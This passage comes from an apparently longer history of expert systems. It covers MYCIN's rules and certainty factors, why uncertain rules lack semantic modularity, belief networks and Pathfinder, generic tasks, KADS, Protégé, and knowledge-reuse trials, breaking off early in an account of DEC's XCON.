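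Tetracycline is an antibiotic that binds to calcium in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. People do not want discoloured teeth, so doctors avoid the drug in young children. The rule includes neither the chemistry nor the preference. Even the age limit is hard to check from the rule alone. Clancey's accounts from the early 1980s give the limit as 8, while those from 1986 and 1993 give it as 7.

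The reason for a rule matters when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows that children are not given tetracycline because it discolours their teeth can break the rule if the infection might kill the child and no other drug is available. Someone who has only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would endanger the child's life.

Clancey's early work treated this kind of support as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993 he thought people construct justifications afterwards, and could produce any number of them, for or against a rule, as circumstances changed. He now preferred to record a *design rationale*, an account of what was wrong with the previous version in use. The chemistry of tetracycline is still a matter of fact, but attaching one permanent reason to each rule would not be enough, because people may later have to weigh the same facts differently.

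Something similar happened with doxycycline, a newer tetracycline. *The Medical Letter*, a prescribing bulletin, notes that it reached the US market in 1967 and binds calcium less readily than the older drugs. Even so, its label warned of tooth staining in children under 8. Doxycycline is also the most effective treatment for Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne disease that is five times more likely to kill children than adults, according to *Misperceptions Keep Kids from Getting Lifesaving Treatment for Tickborne Diseases* (2015), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). CDC's *At a glance* reports a 2012 survey in which 80 per cent of clinicians chose doxycycline for suspected cases in patients over 8, but only 35 per cent did for younger children. CDC thinks this hesitation may contribute to the higher death rate.

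*No visible dental staining in children treated with doxycycline* (2015) reported on dental examinations of children on an American Indian reservation where Rocky Mountain spotted fever was common. Dentists found no staining in the 58 children who had taken the drug before the age of 8, or in the 213 who had not taken it. CDC's *Clinical Care of Rocky Mountain Spotted Fever* now recommends doxycycline as the first choice for suspected cases at any age. Medical Dialogues reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics went further and accepted courses of up to 21 days regardless of age.

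The studies behind this are small. A University of Calgary summary lists two more, with 31 and 38 children, that found no staining. It also lists a telephone survey that reported staining in 2 of 20 children, whose average daily dose was more than twice that in the reservation study. The evidence supports short courses of doxycycline at ordinary doses. It does not cover tetracycline, the older drug that the family is named after.

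Lowering the age in MYCIN's rule would therefore be the wrong edit. An editor would first have to find out whether "tetracycline" in the rule meant one drug or the whole family. If it meant the family, the rule would need an exception for doxycycline that depended on the length of the course, which the rule does not mention. From a note about calcium, the editor would have known what to check in a newer drug, but not that the rule needed attention. According to The Medical Letter, CDC made its statement on tooth staining in response to the discovery that an unusually high proportion of young children with these diseases were dying. This was evidence about how the old advice worked in practice, the kind that Clancey in 1993 wanted people to record.

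## Why a rule's certainty depended on the other rules

Clancey found hidden procedure in the conditions of MYCIN's rules. The certainty factors at the end of the rules had a less obvious problem, which was that they depended on the other rules. Rule 535 gives *Diplococcus* a certainty factor of 0.3 in certain alcoholic patients with meningitis, and this reads like a medical fact that would hold whatever other rules MYCIN had. A specialist who added a rule chose its number on the same assumption, without going through the other 400. This was safe only under conditions that medicine seldom meets.

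According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the 1984 book, Cohen and Axline described their inferences with phrases such as "lends credence to", and the builders first tried to turn these into ordinary probabilities. But N yes-or-no findings can occur in 2^N combinations, and the argument at the time, as Heckerman (2023) recounts in *Heckerthoughts*, was that no human could assess them all once N passed a dozen or so. Diagnostic programs usually avoided this problem by assuming *conditional independence*, which means that among patients with the same disease, one finding makes another no more and no less likely. This assumption is often false, and Shortliffe and Buchanan designed certainty factors in the mid-1970s to do without it.

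### How the numbers combine

When two rules bear on the same conclusion, MYCIN uses *parallel combination*. If the rules contribute factors a and b, the result is:

- a + b − ab, if both are positive
- a + b + ab, if both are negative
- (a + b) divided by (1 − the smaller of the two, ignoring signs), if one is positive and the other negative

Van Melle introduced the last formula in about 1977. Until then, MYCIN subtracted the evidence against a conclusion from the evidence for it. Eight or nine favourable rules could raise a conclusion's certainty to 0.999, but a single unfavourable rule of 0.8 would then cut it to 0.199, which MYCIN treated as unknown. Under van Melle's formula, its certainty falls only to 0.99.

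*Serial combination* applies when one rule's conclusion is another rule's condition. It multiplies the two factors, as in the consultation where 0.8 and 0.8 became 0.64, and gives zero if the evidence is against the condition.

Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* illustrates parallel and serial combination with a story about a burglar alarm. Dr Watson telephones Mr Holmes to say that he can hear the alarm at Holmes's house. Watson is a practical joker, so the rule that concludes "alarm" from his call has a factor of only 0.5. Mrs Gibbons, a more reliable neighbour, also calls, and the rule for her call has a factor of 0.9. A third rule concludes "burglary" from "alarm" with a factor of 0.99. The two calls combine in parallel to 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95, and serial combination gives 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94 for a burglary. A certainty factor measures how far the evidence shifts belief, so this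 is not a 94 per cent chance of a burglary, since Holmes may have begun by thinking burglaries very rare.

### An earthquake on the radio

Holmes now remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm. He turns on the radio and hears that there has been one. Two more rules make a newscast evidence for an earthquake (0.9998) and an earthquake evidence for the alarm (0.95).

The earthquake explains the noise, so Holmes should now think a burglary less likely. The rules instead raise his belief in a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. The newscast supports "alarm" with 0.9998 × 0.95, or about 0.95. Combining this with the 0.95 from the neighbours gives 0.997, which the burglary rule turns into 0.99.

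Each of the five rules is reasonable on its own. The burglary rule works when the evidence for the alarm comes from people who heard it, but fails when the evidence is another possible cause of the alarm. Logical rules do not have this weakness. Given "if two lines are parallel, they do not meet", anyone who knows that two lines are parallel can conclude that they do not meet, however they found out and whatever else they know. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who helped bring probability into artificial intelligence, distinguished the two properties that allow this. *Detachment* means that it does not matter how someone established the condition, and *locality* means that it does not matter what else they know. The burglary rule lacks detachment because its conclusion depends on where the evidence for the alarm came from.

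The obvious repair is a rule that an earthquake is evidence against a burglary, and Heckerman tries one with a factor of −0.7. The rule breaks locality, because its correct effect depends on the neighbours' calls, which its condition does not mention. If neither neighbour has called, news of an earthquake should leave Holmes's belief in a burglary unchanged, but the new rule lowers it. The old path through "alarm" still raises the belief by 0.94. The two effects combine to 0.80 in favour of a burglary, although neither neighbour has called.

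Even on the day of the calls, −0.7 is too weak, because the total comes to 0.96, still higher than before the newscast. A factor of about −0.8 would bring the total back to 0.94, but the right factor depends on the numbers in the other rules, so an editor who changed one of those would have to recalculate it.

### Modular in form but not in meaning

Heckerman and Horvitz (1986), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty*, argued that people had been using one word for two properties. David Heckerman and Eric Horvitz were then students at Stanford. A set of rules has *syntactic modularity* if someone can add or delete a rule without rewriting any of the others. MYCIN had this, which is why Davis could speak of adding a rule to the pot. *Semantic modularity* means that adding or deleting a rule leaves the others as valid as they were. Logical rules have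 both properties. For uncertain rules, Heckerman and Horvitz wrote the second as an equation:

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

Here H is the conclusion, E is the rule's own evidence, e is anything else already known, and ∅ means nothing else is known. The factor must be the same whether or not anything else is known. MYCIN's notation has no place for e, so everyone who wrote a rule assumed that the equation held.

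*On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) uses jelly beans to show that a rule's certainty can depend on what is already known. Someone hands you one of three jars at random. One holds a black bean and a white bean, another holds two white, and the last holds two black. You draw a bean, look at it and put it back. If the first bean is black, the chance that you have the mixed jar stays at one in three, so the rule "if black, then mixed jar" should have a certainty factor of 0. If you have already drawn a white bean, a black one proves that the jar is mixed, so the same rule should have a factor of 1.

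The MYCIN group had come across the problem ten years earlier. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints their e-mails from February and March 1976, when Victor Yu was writing the meningitis rules. Yu used certainty factors as small as 0.05, which were meant to add up until they passed the 0.2 threshold. He had adjusted rules to find a scale that worked with the engine's formulas. Clancey objected that adjusting factors to improve the program's performance undermined the idea of a rule as an independent piece of knowledge. Jan Aikins doubted that a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without harming Yu's system. Yu answered that adding rules was easy anywhere in MYCIN, and that the difficulty came afterwards, when the program started recommending the wrong therapy.

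Clancey then wrote three rules about whether to carry an umbrella. Many clouds and a forecast of a 20 per cent chance of rain each count slightly for rain (0.1), and summer counts strongly against it (−0.9). On a cloudy summer day with that forecast, the formula then in use gave −0.71. Clancey would have said 0.5, because clouds and such a forecast are much stronger evidence of rain in summer than in winter. He admitted he had long assumed that "because a rule looks like a discrete object it is necessarily modular".

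Shortliffe's thesis had already recommended putting dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule. This gives correct answers, but whoever writes the rules has to know which pieces depend on one another and write a rule for each combination. In a version of the Holmes story with one phone call and one newscast, Heckerman and Horvitz needed four rules about burglary, with certainty factors of 0.1, 0.8, −0.01 and −0.05. Each further yes-or-no observation doubles the number of rules.

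### Several reports from one source

Heckerman's other example, taken from Max Henrion, concerns the Chernobyl disaster. Radio, television and newspaper reports all state that thousands of people have died. Suppose each report deserves a certainty factor of 0.6. Parallel combination gives 0.84 for two reports and 0.94 for three. If all three journalists relied on the same telephone interview, the second and third reports add almost nothing, but the formula cannot account for this and still gives 0.94. It overcounts evidence that tends to occur together and undercounts evidence that tends not to. Passages that a retrieval system fetches for a language model may also be copies of one original.

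Even rewording a rule could change the certainty of its conclusion. MYCIN did not allow a rule whose main connective was "or", so the builders split "if A or B or C, then D" into three rules. If the rules are certain, the split makes no difference. But if each rule has a certainty factor of 0.5 and all three findings are present, the three rules together give D a certainty of 0.875, whereas the single rule would have given 0.5.

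### What a certainty factor measures

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. This definition does not fit their formulas. Under the definition, evidence with a factor of 0.7 followed by evidence with a factor of −0.5 changes a belief of 0.4 to 0.41, while the same evidence in the opposite order changes it to 0.76. MYCIN's combining formula gives the same result in either order, as it should.

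Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) gives a definition that does fit. It uses the *likelihood ratio*, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the conclusion is true, divided by its probability if the conclusion is false. The certainty factor is (λ − 1)/λ if λ is at least 1, and λ − 1 otherwise. In the alarm story, Watson calls with probability 0.8 if the alarm has sounded and 0.4 if it has not, so the ratio is 2 and the factor is 0.5. Mrs Gibbons calls with probability 0.4 if it has sounded and 0.04 if it has not, so the ratio is 10 and the factor is 0.9. Multiplying the ratios gives 20, and the factor for that is (20 − 1)/20, or 0.95, the same result as parallel combination of 0.5 and 0.9.

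MYCIN's formula amounts to multiplying likelihood ratios, which is correct only if the evidence is independent both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. Older diagnostic programs had assumed independence only within each disease. MYCIN's formula also requires independence among all patients without the disease, a group that mixes people with different diseases. In that group, one finding changes which of the other diseases is likely, and so changes the chance of the next finding. In the jelly bean example, a jar that is not the mixed one is either all white or all black, so one white bean shows that the rest are white. When three or more answers are possible and only one can be true, the two independence assumptions are practically impossible to satisfy together. Certainty factors were meant to avoid an unrealistic assumption, but they required a stronger one. Shortliffe later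 wrote about these limits with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*.

MYCIN's experts answered loose questions about how strongly they believed a conclusion given the evidence, rather than thinking in likelihood ratios, and some of their numbers also reflected what was at stake. For example, the rule that suggests treating a burned patient for *Pseudomonas* leaves out several other bacteria that infect burns, because *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. The rule's weight partly reflects the danger of missing a *Pseudomonas* infection.

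### Why MYCIN still gave good advice

MYCIN matched the specialists despite all this, and the group wondered how much its exact numbers mattered. In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper reran the ten meningitis cases from MYCIN's formal evaluation with coarser certainty factors. The normal scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1. With three steps, for example, every positive factor became 0, 0.333, 0.666 or 1.

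| Steps on the scale | Cases (of 10) with a different list of organisms | Cases (of 10) with a different therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 |

According to the chapter, this stability arose because MYCIN's chains of reasoning were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the engine seldom had to combine factors except for a few key questions. One drug also covers many organisms, so the list of organisms could change without affecting the prescription.

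This is good evidence that MYCIN's advice did not depend on fine differences between numbers. It is weaker evidence about how rules depend on each other, because rounding every factor does not show what happens when someone adds a rule that overlaps with others. The experiment was also small, and the task was forgiving because MYCIN did not have to name one best diagnosis. According to the chapter, if it had, there would have been reason to doubt that the highest certainty factor would identify the right one.

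Pathfinder, which helped pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes from what they saw under a microscope, had to do something closer to that. In *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, Heckerman fed one expert's probabilities into three formulas and compared the results on 24 usable cases with the diagnosis that the expert's judgement supported. A simple probability calculation that treated the findings as independent agreed with the expert in 17 cases. So did a method closely related to parallel combination, although the expert gave its output somewhat lower marks. A method that applied a + b − ab to the probability of the disease given each finding agreed in only 12. By the expert's valuation of the mistakes, using this method instead of the simple calculation was as bad for a patient as an extra 1 in 100 risk of death. The choice of formula could therefore matter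 in a real system, though with one expert and 24 cases the size of the effect is uncertain.

### Belief networks

Heckerman and Horvitz instead recommended the *belief network*, also called a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow marks a direct dependence. Every node has a table of its probabilities for each combination of values of the nodes that point to it. In the Holmes story, "burglary" and "earthquake" both point to "alarm", "alarm" points to each neighbour's call, and "earthquake" points to "newscast". The builder also makes an assumption by leaving an arrow out. Having no arrow from "burglary" to "Watson's call" means that a burglary affects the call only through the alarm, which would be wrong if Watson were the burglar.

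With Heckerman's probabilities, the chance of a burglary starts at 1 in 10,000. The two calls raise it to about 16 in 10,000, and the newscast then lowers it to about 6 in 10,000. Without any calls, the newscast leaves it at 1 in 10,000. The effect follows from the table for "alarm", which gives the probability of an alarm for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake, so nobody had to write a separate rule to make earthquakes count against burglaries.

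Arrows can also run in the direction that experts find easier. Doctors are more comfortable judging how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom indicates the disease. The first is fairly stable, while the second changes with how common that disease is and how common the other possible causes are. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, so an outbreak could make a certainty factor wrong even if nobody had changed the rule.

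The network also makes local changes easier. Suppose Holmes realises that it is April Fools' Day and his neighbour may be getting even for last year's prank. In the network with one phone call, the editor adds a node for the date, draws an arrow from it to "phone call" and revises that one table. With rules, the set of combination rules would double. Heckerman and Horvitz call the network's advantage a weaker form of modularity. Changing one item can still affect others, but the arrows show the editor which tables to revise, whereas someone editing a fact in a language model's weights has no such guide.

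A belief network requires the expert to answer more questions. The alarm network needs 12 probabilities where the rules needed five factors, although a full table for its six yes-or-no quantities would need 63. The extra work grows considerably at realistic size, and *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) measured it. One version of the program assumed that findings were independent within each disease, and took about 48 hours to build. The version with a belief network took about 85. The expert, Bharat Nathwani, had to supply 13,736 of its 74,854 probabilities, and software computed the rest from those. *A Sensitivity Analysis of Pathfinder: A Follow-up Study* reports that random probabilities left the program almost unable to tell diseases apart, so guessing them would not have worked.

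Nathwani then scored both versions on 53 cases without knowing which was which, and rated the belief network about one point higher out of ten. It was clearly better in 12 cases and clearly worse in three. Stating the dependencies contributed to eight of the 12, although in five of those eight the pathologist using the program had entered no dependent findings. The gain came from Nathwani's probabilities, which were better when he could consider one feature together with another. He had also supplied the knowledge, so his ratings measure how well each version reproduced his own judgement.

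The researchers traced one of the three worse cases to an editing error. The expert had first judged that dead tissue was always present in cat scratch disease, so there was no need to ask how likely another feature, fragments of cell nuclei, would be without it. If someone later changes the probability that dead tissue is absent from zero to a small number, those missing probabilities become necessary. The arrow between the two features recorded the dependence, but the software left users to notice the gap, and the builders missed several such gaps during the final revisions.

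## Why knowledge written for one task did not serve another

Pathfinder's belief network recorded how findings depended on one another, but it was a network for diagnosis. What builders put in a knowledge base also depends on the job they have in mind, which becomes a problem when someone wants to use it for a different job.

Under one of van Melle's car horn rules, a mechanic replaces the relay if it clicks but a test lamp on its green-wire terminal stays dark. An engineer designing the horn circuit of a new car would need the fact behind this rule, that a working relay passes current along the green wire to the horn, but the rule does not state it. The engineer would also need to know how much current the horn draws, and which relay and what thickness of wire can carry it. The mechanic's rules can leave all this out because a mechanic only fits the standard part.

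The two jobs also need knowledge to be grouped differently. Someone looking for a fault wants a hierarchy of kinds of fault, in which a relay fault is one kind of electrical fault, while a designer wants a hierarchy of parts, in which the circuit consists of a button, a relay, a horn and wires.

Tom Bylander and B. Chandrasekaran, of Ohio State University, called this the *interaction problem* in a paper in AAAI's *Proceedings of the Knowledge Acquisition for Knowledge-Based Systems Workshop* (1986). They argued that how people represent knowledge depends strongly on the task it is meant for and on the inference strategy that will use it. In their view, this happens because collecting all the knowledge of a domain would take too long. Builders instead select the part a task requires and write it in a form that suits their inference engine.

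A diagnostic program needs rules that lead from symptoms to faults, while a program that predicts symptoms needs rules that lead from faults to symptoms. Putting both sets into one knowledge base can produce errors. If the program infers that a horn's relay may be faulty, a prediction rule makes it expect the horn to be silent. The diagnostic rules then count that expected silence as evidence of a broken button, so the program becomes more confident of a second fault only because it inferred the first.

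The engine also affects how the rules are written. EMYCIN lets many rules add to the confidence in one conclusion, so each can be a loose association. OPS5 applies one rule at a time, so its rules must match a situation much more exactly. OPS5 also has no construct for a subtask, so the builders of XCON, then called R1, had to group their rules into stages of the design and use programming techniques to move from one stage to the next.

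Bylander and Chandrasekaran therefore rejected the principle that the knowledge base should be separate from the inference engine. They called the separation "artificial" and thought it had actually made builders hide their strategies in the knowledge base. They made a similar objection to meta-rules, arguing that a builder with one clear strategy in mind will fit the domain knowledge to it anyway. NEOMYCIN partly supports this, since its labels for common and serious causes had meaning only in diagnosis. They argued from examples like these and did not measure how much knowledge a second task could reuse.

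### What EMYCIN's successes had in common

If knowledge depends so much on its use, EMYCIN's success with both infections and aircraft wings needs an explanation. Clancey gave one in 1985 with *heuristic classification*, a pattern of reasoning in three steps. MYCIN's route from a blood test to a bacterium shows all three:

1. *Abstract the data.* A white cell count below 2,500 per cubic millimetre is a low count. A low count is one form of suppressed immunity, and a patient with suppressed immunity has weakened defences.
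2. *Match to a class.* Patients with weakened defences tend to get Gram-negative infections.
3. *Refine.* Among the Gram-negative infections, further evidence points to *E. coli*.

The steps before and after the match mostly move up or down a hierarchy, from a number to a category or from a class to one of its members. The match itself uses a heuristic, a rule of thumb that usually holds, to go from one hierarchy (kinds of patient) to another (kinds of infection). SACON followed the same sequence, from calculated stresses to named behaviours such as fatigue, then to a class of analysis, and then to particular MARC features.

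This pattern explains which domains EMYCIN worked in. Backward chaining can go through a ready-made list of answers and look for evidence for each, so the expert only has to supply the abstractions and the matches.

The pattern also suggests which parts of a rule base other programs could use. A program that plans chemotherapy could use the fact that a white cell count below 2,500 is low. The link from weakened defences to Gram-negative infection is mainly useful for finding the cause of an infection. MYCIN's rules often combined the two kinds of knowledge in one list of conditions, so an editor could not extract the first without breaking up the rule.

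### Generic tasks

Chandrasekaran accepted the dependence and used it. A *generic task* combines a type of problem with a form of knowledge and an inference strategy that suit it. In *Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems*, he compared rules, frames and logic to assembly language, because they offer the same constructs for designing a car as for repairing one. His group wrote a separate language for each generic task.

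CSRL, the language for classification, uses a loop called *establish and refine*. The builder arranges the possible diagnoses in a hierarchy and attaches to each the knowledge needed to judge how well it fits the data. The program starts at the top, say with liver disease. If the evidence establishes liver disease, the program considers the more specific diagnoses below it, such as hepatitis and cirrhosis. If the evidence rules it out, the program drops everything below it without asking further questions. Builders can adjust the loop, for example to try common diseases before rare ones.

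Diagnosis combines several generic tasks rather than being one itself. Classification yields a handful of plausible causes, and a patient may have more than one of them. A second tool, PEIRCE, assembles an explanation. It takes the most important finding still unexplained, adds the best hypothesis that would explain it, and removes any hypothesis that has become superfluous. It repeats this until every finding is explained or no hypotheses are left. DSPL, a tool for routine design, stores a hierarchy of components with ready-made plans for each. It passes a failure up the hierarchy until it finds advice on how to repair the design.

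As with EMYCIN, builders could replace the subject matter and keep the package, and they could now also choose a package to fit the job. But the knowledge they wrote was still tied to the package's method. For example, Dubin-Johnson syndrome is a harmless inherited disorder that resembles cholestasis, a blockage in the flow of bile, because both cause jaundice. Bylander and Chandrasekaran recommend placing it under cholestasis in a CSRL hierarchy, so that the loop will reach it when the evidence suggests cholestasis. This works for diagnosis, but a program that chose treatments from the same hierarchy might treat the harmless syndrome as a kind of blockage.

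Local changes could also go wrong. If CSRL never considers a disease, the knowledge about that disease may be sound, and the fault may lie in its parent in the hierarchy, which the evidence seldom establishes. The editor then has to move the disease, lower the parent's threshold or find more evidence for the parent. To find the error, the editor has to understand CSRL's control loop as well as the medicine.

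Other researchers accepted the idea of a higher level of description but doubted that builders would know how to use it. Johnson and Zualkernan, in *Responses to "Generic tasks as building blocks for knowledge-based systems"*, objected that there seemed to be no way yet to map a field's knowledge onto a generic task, or to decide how to combine several. Chandrasekaran replied that his group had guidelines for some classes of problem, and that no single decomposition would suit every domain. Chandrasekaran (1989), in *Task-Structures, Knowledge Acquisition and Learning*, explains why. One field may have experts who can judge a hypothesis by grouping the evidence step by step, while another has records from which to calculate probabilities. The better method is the one the available knowledge can support, so the choice of method depends on the knowledge as well as shaping it.

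### Asking experts only for what a method needs

John McDermott, who had built R1 at Carnegie Mellon, worked with colleagues on a related approach called *role-limiting methods*. Each method is a fixed procedure in which domain knowledge can play only a few roles, and a tool built around the procedure interviews the expert to fill them. *Knowledge Acquisition for Large Knowledge Bases* (Gil, 2001) gives the example of heuristic classification, whose main roles are classes and features. A doctor would supply diseases as the classes and patient data as the features, while a computer engineer would supply failures and symptoms.

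SALT, one of these tools, gathered knowledge for *propose and revise*, a method for problems whose answers are built from parts. It was first used to configure elevators. The program proposes a value for each part of the design, such as the size of the motor, and checks it against the constraints. If a value breaks a constraint, the program applies a *fix*, a change the expert suggested for that case. SALT therefore asks the expert for ways of proposing a value, constraints and fixes, and it can detect when one is missing, such as when a constraint has no fix.

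The people who wrote MYCIN's rules could influence the next question by placing a condition early in a rule, whereas an expert using SALT described elevators and left the sequence to the method. The expert still had to supply knowledge in the form that the method required. A fix is elevator engineering, but it would be of little use to a program that never revises its proposals.

In Gil's account, the main drawback is that each tool has one method built in, while most systems of realistic size need several. Builders would have needed a new interviewing tool for each method and some way to combine the results.

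KADS, a methodology that European researchers developed from the 1980s, separated more of these elements. Much of the work took place at the University of Amsterdam under Bob Wielinga and Joost Breuker. KADS is a way of describing expertise before anyone writes the program, and it divides the description into layers:

- The *domain layer* holds the concepts and relations of the field, such as the fact that a white cell count below 2,500 is low.
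- The *inference layer* holds basic steps such as "abstract" and "match", along with the roles that domain knowledge plays in them, such as "finding" and "hypothesis".
- The *task layer* sets the order of the steps, for example whether to abstract all the findings first or to pick a hypothesis and then look for findings.
- A *strategic layer*, in early versions, chose among tasks.

The domain layer represents a disease as a disease, and the disease becomes a hypothesis only when the inference layer assigns it that role. A designer could therefore reuse the domain layer with different roles, or keep the inference steps and change their order.

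KADS, however, separated the elements on paper. Jean-Marc David, an engineer who built a system for diagnosing faults in large rotating machines, noted in a response to Chandrasekaran that a task structure made explicit to collect knowledge might not survive in the finished application. A team could separate the layers in its design and then write a program that mixed them again, in which case the people who later maintained the program might have gained nothing from the separation.

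### Protégé and the cost of the connections

Protégé, which Mark Musen began at Stanford in the 1980s, built the separation of knowledge from method into software. It grew out of an editor that let cancer specialists enter treatment plans for ONCOCIN. The first version could generate similar editors for other kinds of clinical trial, but they all assumed ONCOCIN's way of planning. Its successor in the 1990s, Protégé-II, let builders replace the problem-solving method.

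This version used two kinds of *ontology*, an explicit vocabulary that lists the kinds of thing in a domain, their properties and their relations. A domain ontology might define elevator, motor and cable. Each method had its own ontology, and the one for propose and revise would define parameter, constraint and fix. The builder then wrote *mappings* between the two, for example to state that the size of a motor is a parameter. In this way, Musen's group moved propose and revise from elevators to molecular biology, where they used it to work out how the parts of a ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, are arranged in space.

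The method thus passed the substitution test in a field unlike the original one. The domain knowledge and the method no longer had to share a vocabulary, but builders had to write and maintain a third component, the mappings between them. A change to either the knowledge or the method could break those mappings.

Gil's own system, EXPECT, centres on this dependence. Each method uses only some parts of an ontology, and different methods use different parts. EXPECT records which facts each method uses as it assembles a program. When someone adds a fact, EXPECT can prompt them for whatever else the methods need in order to use it. If a shared ontology changes, the same kind of record could limit warnings to the changes that affect a given system. EXPECT shows editors where the coupling is, as the arrows of a belief network do, but does not remove it.

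### One knowledge base for every task

Yumi Iwasaki, Richard Keller and Edward Feigenbaum, of Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory, thought Chandrasekaran had given up on reuse too early. In their response to his paper, they imagined a car maker with separate knowledge bases for design, manufacturing, testing and diagnosis. Much of the content would be the same but in different forms, and the company would pay to write it each time and then to keep the copies consistent. They proposed one large knowledge base covering the physical structure of cars, the relevant physics, government regulations and practical experience. Programs could reason from it directly or use it to generate smaller, faster knowledge bases for each task. They conceded that it might not be possible to represent knowledge without some assumptions about its use, and wanted the notation to make those assumptions explicit.

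In *An answer to commentators on the paper "Generic tasks as building blocks"*, Chandrasekaran replied that his laboratory already did something similar. Its *functional representation* describes how the structure of a device produces its behaviour. For the horn, it would state that pressing the button closes the relay, which then passes the current that sounds the horn. The group's software could use such a description to derive a hierarchy of malfunctions and the knowledge for recognising them, in a form that CSRL could run. If the engineers changed the design, they would update the description and generate the diagnostic knowledge again. The same description could also help with design, which is what the engineer in the horn example needed.

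The Stanford group hoped for a single rich notation beneath all the specialised ones, while Chandrasekaran expected the general language to be a union of languages, each suited to one kind of task. He regarded the functional representation as one of them. He argued that a notation became general by suppressing the links between knowledge and its use, and that those links made it efficient.

A notation for knowledge stores facts, but it also embodies a partial theory of what reasoning is and which conclusions are worth drawing. MYCIN's rules represent medicine as links from findings to diseases. INTERNIST, another diagnostic program of the period, held a description of the typical case of each disease and compared patients with it. Both notations can express that hepatitis causes jaundice, but they lead the program, and the expert filling it, to different next steps. Without such guidance,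 the inference engine would have to search through everything that follows from the facts.

Chandrasekaran, Josephson and Benjamins write in *The Ontology of Tasks and Methods* that what exists should not depend on what people want to do with the knowledge. The intended use does affect which facts are recorded. A vocabulary of fruit written for choosing pesticides would record different aspects from one written for chefs. A chef would find nothing false in the first, but it might leave out flavour. The paper recommends stating what each method assumes about the domain knowledge, so that anyone reusing that knowledge can check for such gaps beforehand.

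### Tests of reuse

From about 1990, researchers tried to compare their approaches in the Sisyphus exercises, in which several groups solved the same problems. The first problem was to assign the members of a research group to offices, subject to constraints such as keeping smokers apart from non-smokers. The second was the elevator problem from SALT, which came with a common written description and a ready-made ontology. The groups' methods and tools included KADS and Protégé-II.

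The exercises showed that quite different models could handle the same problem. They did not measure how much effort each group spent or how much earlier work it reused, so they could not show that any approach allowed reuse with less effort. The elevator problem was also an imperfect test of neutral knowledge, because its description came from a system that already used propose and revise, and the description included the fixes.

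Neches, Fikes and colleagues (1991) complained in *Enabling Technology For Knowledge Sharing* that developers had to build a new knowledge base from scratch for almost every system. In the late 1990s DARPA, the US defence research agency, funded a larger trial, the High Performance Knowledge Bases programme, in which teams led by Teknowledge and SAIC built systems to answer questions about international crises. One example, from *Ontology Construction Tool Kit* (Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues, 2000), asked what risks Iran might expect if it sponsored terrorist attacks in Saudi Arabia. A satisfactory answer would be that sponsoring them violates international norms and may lead to sanctions.

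The organisers designed the first year's test to separate general knowledge from answers prepared for particular questions. They released a crisis scenario months ahead and sample questions several weeks ahead. They then tested the systems on 110 new questions, gave the teams four days to make improvements, and asked the same questions again. To check whether the improvements were general, they also asked a further batch of similar questions. Next, they widened the scenario and repeated the procedure. Specialists graded the answers for correctness, the quality of the explanation and the sources cited.

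The builders could start from an *upper ontology* of roughly 3,000 general terms, drawn largely from Cyc, a long-running project to encode common sense. In *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?*, Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues (1999) studied how much the teams reused in that first year. The study found that some kinds of prior knowledge helped more than others, and that several factors affected how much the teams used it.

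Chaudhri and colleagues report that SRI International, a research institute on the SAIC team, needed only a small fraction of the development time to translate the upper ontology into its own system's format. Understanding the ontology was a separate step, for which SRI relied on the documentation and a graphical browser. In the first year, SRI then reused only the names of the terms and the text explaining them. This saved it from inventing a vocabulary, but it did not reuse the class relationships and axioms, from which a program could draw conclusions.

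In the second year they used an algorithm that cuts out a *slice* of the ontology. It starts from the terms the new application needs and adds the classes those terms refer to, then the parents of those classes and related items, until it finds nothing more to add. They state as a theorem, without printing a proof, that any conclusion about the starting terms that follows from the whole ontology also follows from the slice. They also describe a smaller slice that leaves out intermediate classes of no interest to the application. An ontology's users could then ignore the parts they disagreed with, provided the application did not need them.

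This is better evidence for reuse than the Sisyphus exercises, because the systems had to answer questions their builders had not seen. But an upper ontology avoids much of the interaction problem because it contains few of the rules a particular task needs. It can supply a definition of "terrorist group", but the builders still have to write the knowledge about how sponsorship leads to sanctions. Reuse on this scale was also unusual. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse*, from 1998, reports promising first results but notes that few examples had yet been published and that importing other people's components remained difficult.

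SRI's team had to adapt even these general terms to its software. The upper ontology expressed some relationships as functional predicates, and the team converted them all into ordinary relations. The team explains that people often make such conversions so that the target system can reason more efficiently.

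## Changing a large rule base: XCON and GARVAN-ES1

The teams in the DARPA trial had only a few days to improve their systems. People who depend on a knowledge base at work correct it for years, and each correction comes on top of earlier ones, as when engineers make a long series of edits to one language model. XCON, which configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), and GARVAN-ES1, which commented on thyroid tests in Sydney, both went through years of such corrections, so they show how the local change test turns out after the first few hundred changes.

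### What XCON did for Digital

DEC let customers choose from many options, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and decide where about 90 components should go. DEC had tried several times to write an ordinary program for this and failed. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott recalls that his first version of XCON had about 250 rules, took three person-months and handled simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. Five months later it had 750 rules, so the special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

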